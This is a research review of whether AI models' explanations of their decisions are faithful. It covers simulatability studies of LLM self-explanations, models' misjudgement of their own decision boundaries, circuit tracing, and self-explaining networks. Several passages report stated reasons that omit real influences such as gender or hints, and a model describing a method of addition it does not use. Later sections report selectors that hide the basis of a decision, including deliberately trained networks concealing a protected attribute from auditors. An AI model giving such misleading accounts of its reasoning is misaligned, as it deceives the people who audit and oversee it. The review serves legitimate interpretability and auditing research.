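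The two sets of results on people may differ partly because the experimenters asked about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that a person might sensibly care about, such as the size of a home, and listed all of them, whereas hardly anyone would defend choosing stockings because they were on the right. The evidence on language models divides similarly. Models can report fairly well how they weigh the attributes of a condo, even when the weights are strange, but their stated reasons often omit the influence of a candidate's gender or a planted hint. An auditor is usually looking for influences like these, so an accurate report of how a model weighs income and debts is little evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

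## Can an incomplete list still predict what the model will do?

People often don't need all of a model's reasons, because a partial explanation is still useful if it lets them predict what the model will do with similar inputs. This is the best argument for short explanations. Suppose a doctor reads that a model diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age and chest pain. The doctor can then guess how the model would assess a younger patient without chest pain, even if a dozen other facts also affected the diagnosis.

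*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers yes to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader.

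*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) argues that explanations should be general enough for readers to predict how the model treats other inputs, and precise enough for those predictions to be right. These aims can conflict. "All aquatic animals swim" supports many predictions, some of them wrong, while "dolphins have fins and tails" is less likely to mislead but doesn't help the reader predict the model's answer about starfish.

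### Predicting with and without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability as follows:

1. A model reads a patient's record, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient whose record differs in one or two features.
3. An observer sees both records and the model's first answer, and predicts its answer for the second patient.
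4. The observer makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The model answers for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If $a_{\text{without}}$ and $a_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with explanations, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}.$$

The normalised gain is 1 if the explanations make every prediction right, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make predictions worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent. That is 7.4 of a possible 26 points, a normalised gain of 0.28.

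The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The observers were five language models, mostly smaller ones. Six of the seven datasets contained records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees quitting, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of inputs. In the six sets of records, the second input was always another real record, which avoids a problem in other tests, where inputs can describe people who could not exist.

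Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
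| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading, and found that they made up 5 to 15 per cent of explanations. That label may be too harsh for some of them, because the definition doesn't require observers to have been right before reading the explanation. It may therefore include inputs that were hard to predict anyway.

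The smallest models gave the worst explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations weren't reliably better. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, about twice the actual figure.

In one comparison, the Qwen models' explanations to users, which averaged 135 words, helped observers more than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. But those explanations were still a paragraph long, and a bare list can do much worse. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used an attribution method to find the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer to a question. They gave the top-ranked parts to an observer, who had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage.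 The top sentence raised the observer's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points on average, and the top three sentences raised it by 16.9. The top-ranked words hardly helped, even when the observer got three.

### What the observer already knew

An observer can predict a model's decisions well without learning anything from an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label texts, such as which occupation it would assign to a short biography. The classifier labelled half of the texts correctly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 50 per cent. Observers given only a description of the task and the names of the labels scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

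Comparing predictions with and without the explanation controls for this general knowledge, because the observer has it both times. By this measure, the explanations in Poché and colleagues' study added little. When the researchers hid the label names, so that observers had to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", the most successful "explanation" was one that revealed which name belonged to which class, which doesn't explain how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only reveals the label names as a comparison, and testing more inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

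Even after the subtraction, any sensible text might help, whoever wrote it. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' observers expected too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the observer, compared with 12 to 20 per cent when they had explanations. Perhaps a good defence of the first answer simply persuaded observers that the model would give it again.

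To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used no observers from either model's family. The normalised gain averaged 30 to 36 per cent with a model's own explanations, depending on the family, and 28 to 33 per cent with the substitutes, so the substitutes produced about nine-tenths as much gain.

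The substitutes may have been partly accurate, since two models that give the same answer may well have similar reasons. If so, most of the gain could come from accurately describing how language models in general treat such records. Only the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points are evidence that a model knows something about itself that other models don't.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked at the company longer. All five observers correctly predicted a model's answer for the second employee when given that model's own explanation, but were wrong when given the other model's.

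In a forum post about the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that this advantage might come from introspection or from facts the models learned about their own behaviour during training. Either would be useful to an observer without making the explanation complete.

### Good on average

Explanations can help predict a model's decisions on average and still fail on the inputs that matter most. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, though its explanations never mentioned gender.

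A few such failures barely affect an average. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs test whether gender matters. Even if the explanations led an observer to get all ten wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, and a gain of eight or nine points on the other pairs would more than offset the loss. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. In the forum post, they add that their datasets are only loosely related to AI safety.

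The normalised gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes data but only 6.0 per cent on the Moral Machines dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4 per cent). Hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the failures elsewhere. In income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

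Some failures come from details that people are unlikely to test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator to look for surprising behaviour in responses to real prompts. One prompt contained a line of code that picks a random number. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names suggested a range that the code didn't follow. Pairs of patient records that differ in age or blood pressure wouldn't reveal this kind of weakness.

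People may also benefit less from explanations than the language models that stand in for them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that didn't determine the model's answer. An explanation that greatly raises confidence but barely raises accuracy could be worse than none for a reader deciding how far to trust a model.

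### A true list that predicts badly

A sufficient reason can be true and still lead to bad predictions. The earlier applicant had all five features, but A and B were enough for approval. An observer who thought this pair was the model's whole rule would expect a refusal whenever either was missing. Fifteen other applicants differ from the original in one or two features, and the model approves them all. The observer would be wrong about nine of them, while someone with no explanation who predicted approval every time would be right about all fifteen.

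A list can also predict well without being sufficient or necessary. The lender described earlier approves anyone with a job and proof of it, or a house and proof of it. If every employed person in the data has payslips, "has a job" correctly predicts approval for all of them. But a job isn't sufficient without proof, and it isn't necessary for applicants who also have a house and a deed. Testing only on real records wouldn't reveal the missing condition, because the data include nobody with a job but no proof.

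Predictive success therefore supports only the claim that the explanation works for inputs like those in the test. This may be all a doctor needs for the next patient. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model would ever use gender, or to an applicant with unusual circumstances.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

A model could describe itself more exactly by giving the smallest change to an input that would flip its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three artificial datasets with only two to four features each, so they could run a model on every possible input and find the smallest change that flipped its answer.

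When asked for any change that would flip their predictions about a person's income, the models succeeded 97 per cent of the time on average, but they often changed far more than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, o3 proposed the largest house allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four floors) in 46 per cent of cases. A buyer learns almost nothing from hearing that such a house would count as expensive. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest change only 2.9 per cent of the time.

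Explicitly asking for the smallest change raised this to 14.9 per cent, but the models then tended to change too little. On the income data, only 36 per cent of the proposed changes flipped the prediction.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four houses in a separate test. Unstable predictions don't explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of the changes that had failed did so under every wording. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

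These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Larger models are better at rewriting a text so that their own prediction changes. But *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also found that asking models to name their key reasons before rewriting could make the results look better than they were. The edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they flipped the prediction less often.

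*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to an input it had rewritten could change a lot depending on whether its original answer and the request to rewrite were still in the conversation. A fair test of whether the rewrite flips the answer therefore has to use the rewritten input in a fresh conversation.

These results are compatible with the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. An observer may only need to know that age matters to predict the answer for a patient twenty years younger, but finding the smallest change in age that flips the answer requires knowing the exact threshold. A patient who asks how far to lower their blood pressure also needs a threshold, and the model's own estimate of it is a poor substitute for running the model on several values.

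## Do short lists of internal parts explain more than short lists of inputs?

Running a model on changed inputs shows what its output depends on, but not how the model computes it. For example, changing any one digit in 36 + 59 changes the answer, so the only sufficient reason for 95 is all four digits. This is true of any correct method of addition, so it doesn't show which one the model uses.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 by two parallel routes. One makes a rough estimate, ending in a part of the network that responds when the sum is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a part that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining a sum near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

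When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The network does add the 6 and the 9, but it makes an estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them through a different process.

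Evidence for the two routes has to come from inside the network. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the parts that respond to the final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. It was still in the nineties, but its last digit now matched that of 9 + 9, as if the second route had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92, from 6 + 6, so the two-route account is not exact.

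### Testing a circuit

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's internal parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. The parts can be single neurons or larger units such as attention heads, which move information between words. Circuits are tested in much the same way as lists of input features. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled, necessary if disabling it destroys the behaviour, and irreducible if it has no superfluous parts.

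Disabling a part means replacing its value with another, so the choice of baseline matters here too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Giving the chosen neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions also did almost nothing. Those values barely varied between questions, so the model depended on a constant signal from the neurons, not on information about a particular capital. Many researchers would take the zeroing result alone as evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals.

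Irreducibility is also trickier inside a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two on/off inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. The first part copies $x_2$, the next two both copy $x_1$ and cancel each other, and the last three also cancel out, so the output always equals $x_2$. The first three parts are therefore a sufficient circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, so a program that tries them one at a time finds nothing to drop. Yet removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves only the first part, which is sufficient on its own.

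A working circuit can break when it gains a part, just as a δ-sufficient reason can fail when it gains a feature. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, adding parts can't break a circuit that has to work for a whole range of values of the disabled parts. Deleting unneeded parts then gives an irreducible circuit, and the hitting-set relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons has a counterpart for circuits.

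### How small circuits are

The smallest circuits come from networks that researchers trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for circuits for 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

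The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the position where the closing mark belongs. Across the tasks, the circuits preserved performance when every other node was held at its average value, and removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

A list of inputs would be shorter, since the opening mark alone determines which closing mark is right. But the circuit can reveal weaknesses that the input list doesn't suggest. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did get long nested lists wrong, as did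 ordinary models of similar ability.

Understanding each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied closely took about a researcher-day, and their short description of the bracket circuit still leaves out 59 minor parts. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they don't expect sparse models to match the best ones. Sparsity does seem to make even single weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

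For ordinary models, Ameisen and colleagues build an *attribution graph*, the method behind the addition example. They first train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is made of millions of detectors. Each is active only rarely, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The literature calls these detectors "features" too, although they are not parts of the input. The graph shows which detectors were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

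The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers make the outputs match exactly by adding correction terms, which nobody can interpret. In a representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt by way of the detectors, and the other 39 per cent came from the corrections.

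The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them. They show what pruning loses for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are a lot for a reader, so researchers group them by hand into a few labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as detectors for "this is a math problem". Treating such a diagram as the complete cause of an answer therefore goes beyond what the researchers tested.

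Some graphs also leave out the interesting step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a detector for text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention heads, and the method takes their attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

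Hadad and colleagues test sufficiency most thoroughly. They use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small range, and compare this with the usual practice of checking a sample of inputs. The circuits are made of neurons for the digits dataset and image filters for the other three datasets.

| Images | Parts, sampled | Sampled circuits that held throughout the range | Parts, proved | Time to prove |
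|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Road signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits failed, but adding an average of one to three parts was enough for a guarantee. However, these are all small vision networks.

### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

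Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such searches are in the worst case. Their results cover multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form a large part of every language model. They disable neurons by setting them to zero.

| Question | For one known input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
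| Can at most $k$ neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most $k$ neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Finding a small circuit that works for one input is easier than finding a shortest sufficient reason, because checking a proposed circuit takes a single run. A circuit that must work on all inputs has to be checked against every one of them, which puts the problem back in the harder complexity class. The search is no easier for shallow networks, and no fast method can be relied on to come arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also used their techniques to strengthen an earlier result about inputs, showing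 that finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

Some less demanding problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If we switch off a network's neurons in a fixed order, the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks it. A program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range where it must lie, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of superfluous neurons.

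Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which tests parts one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

It is also easy to find neurons that respond to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other examples. The last question in the table becomes manageable if the given set of neurons is small. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a set of twelve neurons.

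### Rival circuits and human labels

Yavuz used those subsets to study two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. He set 12 neurons to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is, and the model then answered "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 were enough to produce this answer.

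Often, two groups with no neuron in common could each make the model prefer the wrong answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together could flip the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer. These samples are tiny, but larger claims about circuits also have the problem that very different sets of parts can produce the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits that both do a standard language task perfectly but share only 4.1 per cent of their combined parts.

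Rival circuits are a bigger problem than rival lists of inputs, because researchers look inside a network to learn which method it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could replicate a small network's behaviour without error, and that several algorithms could perfectly match its internal activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of this kind of ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

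The choice of parts also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. When the parts were attention heads and other large blocks, those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit. But with one of their two discovery methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to the task, with a gap of 29 points, but less stable, with recurring neurons making up only 4 per cent of a typical circuit. Neither kind of part gave a list that was both specific to the task and stable across examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that circuits may vary between examples partly because a model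 handles different examples of one task by different mechanisms.

A list of neurons also means nothing to a reader until someone labels them, and the labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one detector as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake by plotting its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so a wrong label on a detector for harmful requests would be much harder to catch.

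Showing that a stated reason is false doesn't require a settled description of the mechanism. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and described addition differently, as rotating a helix on which the models place numbers. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two descriptions as complementary, and researchers may not settle on the best one for a long time. But neither description includes carrying the 1, so an auditor could doubt the model's claim that it did so without choosing between them.

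## Can a network be trained so that a short list is true of it?

The theorems about how hard it is to find a shortest sufficient reason apply to a network that already exists, but a designer can also change the network. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which can include a penalty for lists of reasons that are long or false. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues tried this with a method they call sufficient subset training.

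### Two outputs and a second run

The network has two outputs. One is the usual decision, and the other gives every feature a number between 0 and 1. The features that get at least 0.5 form the list of reasons. During training, the network processes each example twice. The first run produces a decision and a list. For the second run, the program keeps the listed features at their actual values and replaces all the others. The loss has three parts:

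$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}} + \xi\, L_{\text{size}}.$$

The first part penalises wrong decisions. The second penalises the network when its decisions in the two runs differ. The third is the sum of the numbers in the second output, so lowering it shortens the list. Without this part, the network could list everything.

The program can replace the unlisted features in three ways, which match the three readings of "whatever the other features are". It can set them to a baseline such as zeros, draw random values, or search a small range for the values most likely to change the decision (an adversarial attack).

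The table gives results for attacks that could change each unlisted pixel by up to 0.12. Anchors and SIS explained ordinary networks, while the new method explained networks trained for the purpose.

| Images | Method | Pixels listed | Lists that survived the attack | Seconds per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.11 |
| Handwritten digits | SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 4.3 |
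| Handwritten digits | Subset training | 1.4% | 99.3% | about 0.000001 |
| Small photographs | Anchors | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.8 |
| Small photographs | SIS | 0.9% | 84.6% | 195 |
| Small photographs | Subset training | 13.0% | 90.4% | about 0.00001 |
| Large photographs | Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| Large photographs | SIS | 0.2% | 77.3% | 262 |
| Large photographs | Subset training | 0.5% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

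The speed comes from doing the work during training, which takes at least twice as much computation as usual. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits but fell by 2.0 on the small photographs and 4.7 on the large ones.

The survival rates are not guarantees, because an attack can miss an exception that a verifier would find. The results for Anchors suggest how much this could matter. In this test, 97.5 per cent of its digit lists survived, but a verifier had confirmed only 25 per cent of its lists on a different digit network, even though the unlisted pixels could change much less in that test. Training against attacks also tends to make a network less sensitive to small changes anywhere in the image, so even a poorly chosen list may pass. There is also no proof that the lists are the shortest possible, or even irreducible.

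For text, the training produced lists that preserved the decision much more often but were not short. On film reviews, with mask tokens in place of the unlisted words, the lists contained 29 per cent of the text and preserved the decision 98 per cent of the time. SIS did about as well with 23 per cent of the text. Lists from Anchors contained 1 per cent and preserved the decision 40 per cent of the time. When random words replaced the unlisted ones, the trained network's lists grew to half of the review. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

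### When the choice of features carries the answer

When random values replaced the unlisted pixels of the digits, the lists averaged 0.65 per cent of the image, or about five pixels, and still preserved the decision for 99.1 per cent of test images. This result looks too good, because it is hard to see how five pixels surrounded by noise could show which of ten digits someone wrote. One possibility is that the network's choice of pixels encodes the answer.

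Suppose a network marks pixel 1 whenever it recognises a cat and pixel 2 whenever it recognises a dog. In the second run, everything except the marked pixel is blank. No real photograph looks like that, so the network can learn to answer "cat" when only pixel 1 is visible without changing its decisions about ordinary photographs. The loss is low because the list has one feature and the decision stays the same, even though the network recognised the cat from pixels that are not on the list.

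Very short lists can carry a lot of information this way. There are 784 ways to choose one pixel of a digit image and about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five, and a code for the ten digits needs only ten different choices.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens in practice with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A *selector* sees the whole input and passes on a few features, and a *predictor* makes the decision from those features alone. When the selector could pass on only one pixel, the pair still classified 96 per cent of the digits correctly. Jethani and colleagues also proved that the problem comes from what such training rewards. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and longer lists are penalised, only lists of at most one feature can achieve the best possible score.

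The selector can also leave out a real reason. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. If the selector lists the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, the predictor can infer the troponin result from which test it receives. Troponin then affects every prediction without appearing on any list. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds that L2X and a similar method can still leak information in a less restrictive setting, where a feature matters only by the range its value falls in, such as below or above zero.

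*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines a selector as leaking the label if knowing which features it chose changes the probability of the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. For example, the network's choice of pixel 1 can reveal that an image shows a cat, even though the pixel's brightness gives almost no evidence of one.

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is a separate evaluator, trained on inputs with randomly hidden features. Because random hiding can't encode a prediction, the evaluator can learn only what the visible features reveal. It can check finished lists or replace the predictor while the selector trains. This makes it much harder for the selector to encode a prediction in its choice of features, but it doesn't catch every case. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), researchers deliberately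 encoded predictions about film reviews by choosing words based on how strongly they were associated with each label. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, which was high enough to pass the check. Such words are evidence about the label, but that doesn't show that the model relied on them.

### Trivial explanations in graph networks

Researchers have defined the goal of this kind of training most precisely for graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, a selector picks out part of the graph, and a classifier receives only that part as input.

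*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines a *trivial explanation* as a smallest part of the graph that, on its own, gets the same label as the whole graph. The paper proves that, for several popular designs, a perfectly accurate network has the lowest possible loss exactly when all its explanations are trivial. The proof assumes that the selector either keeps or drops each part completely. Because a perfectly accurate network makes no mistakes, only the penalty for explanation size remains, and this is lowest when each explanation is as small as it can be while keeping the label.

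Sometimes this is a good result. If the task is to detect a pattern, such as a certain group of atoms, the trivial explanation for a positive answer is also an irreducible sufficient reason. But suppose one classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has one. A single edge with its two endpoints passes both tests, so whenever both classifiers answer yes, their trivial explanations are the same single edges. In a triangle, one edge is enough to guarantee a yes from the first classifier but not from the second, because the third node could lose its edges and become isolated. Removing everything except that edge and its endpoints hides this difference, because it removes the third node too.

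Azzolin and colleagues also prove that trivial explanations can have zero faithfulness. Their measure is the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score, so it is zero if either score is. When a graph has several edges, any one of them guarantees the answer "has an edge", but deleting it doesn't change the answer because the others remain. The necessity score is therefore zero, even though the explanation is true. The single edge is a shortest sufficient reason, but it isn't necessary, just as "A and B" was enough for the five-feature applicant but not necessary.

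### Green and violet nodes

A more serious failure occurs when the listed part has nothing to do with the task. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the network has to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check the node's colour. The pair is always right, and Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five designs the loss is as low as possible.

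They then deliberately trained networks to do this, using background patches as explanations for handwritten digits and punctuation marks as explanations for film reviews. Accuracy usually stayed about the same, so a company could use this method to hide that its model uses a protected attribute.

The same failure appeared without any manipulation, when the researchers trained networks normally but tuned them for short explanations. Three designs reached between 82 and 84 per cent accuracy on the film reviews, so their accuracy did not indicate which explanations were informative. One highlighted emotional words, another highlighted punctuation and common words such as "the", and the third returned the whole text.

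To detect such cases, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation, puts back various parts of the rest of the graph, and checks whether the network's answer ever changes. For example, keeping the violet node and putting back more red nodes than blue ones will expose the problem. The table shows how often this test and three older ones rejected the planted explanations of one design, GSAT. Each test could try up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

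| Data | Remove everything else | Swap in the rest of another graph | Remove random edges | Extension test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12% | 3% | 11% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 99% | 70% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 51% | 7% | 14% | 62% |

An ideal test would reject every bad explanation. The extension test was the most consistent, but it still missed about half of those for the red and blue nodes. More attempts per graph raised the rejection rate to about 65 per cent. The test can also reject a good explanation because a partial graph looks unlike anything in the training data. It can't detect irrelevant items in a list that also contains the real reasons.

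### A second selector that tries to mislead

A network can be trained so that private codes stop working, rather than checked for them afterwards. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this with three networks. Merlin picks features that should lead to the right answer. Morgana picks features from the same input that should lead to a wrong one. Arthur makes the decision without information about which network picked the features, and can answer "don't know".

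Suppose Merlin and Arthur use pixel 1 as a code for cats. Dog photographs have a pixel 1 too, so Morgana can show Arthur pixel 1 from a dog photograph and get the answer "cat". To avoid this mistake, Arthur must answer "don't know" when he sees pixel 1 alone. That makes the code useless to Merlin, so he does better by showing something that dogs don't have.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data, with a model, Arthur, meant to accept only men and a Merlin that could show it one field at a time. They penalised Merlin for showing the field "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate by sex while the explanations looked harmless. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A larger penalty made Merlin hide that field, but accuracy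 fell to 45 per cent, close to chance. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data. When these fields were available, Merlin could show them instead of "sex", because they also reveal a person's sex.

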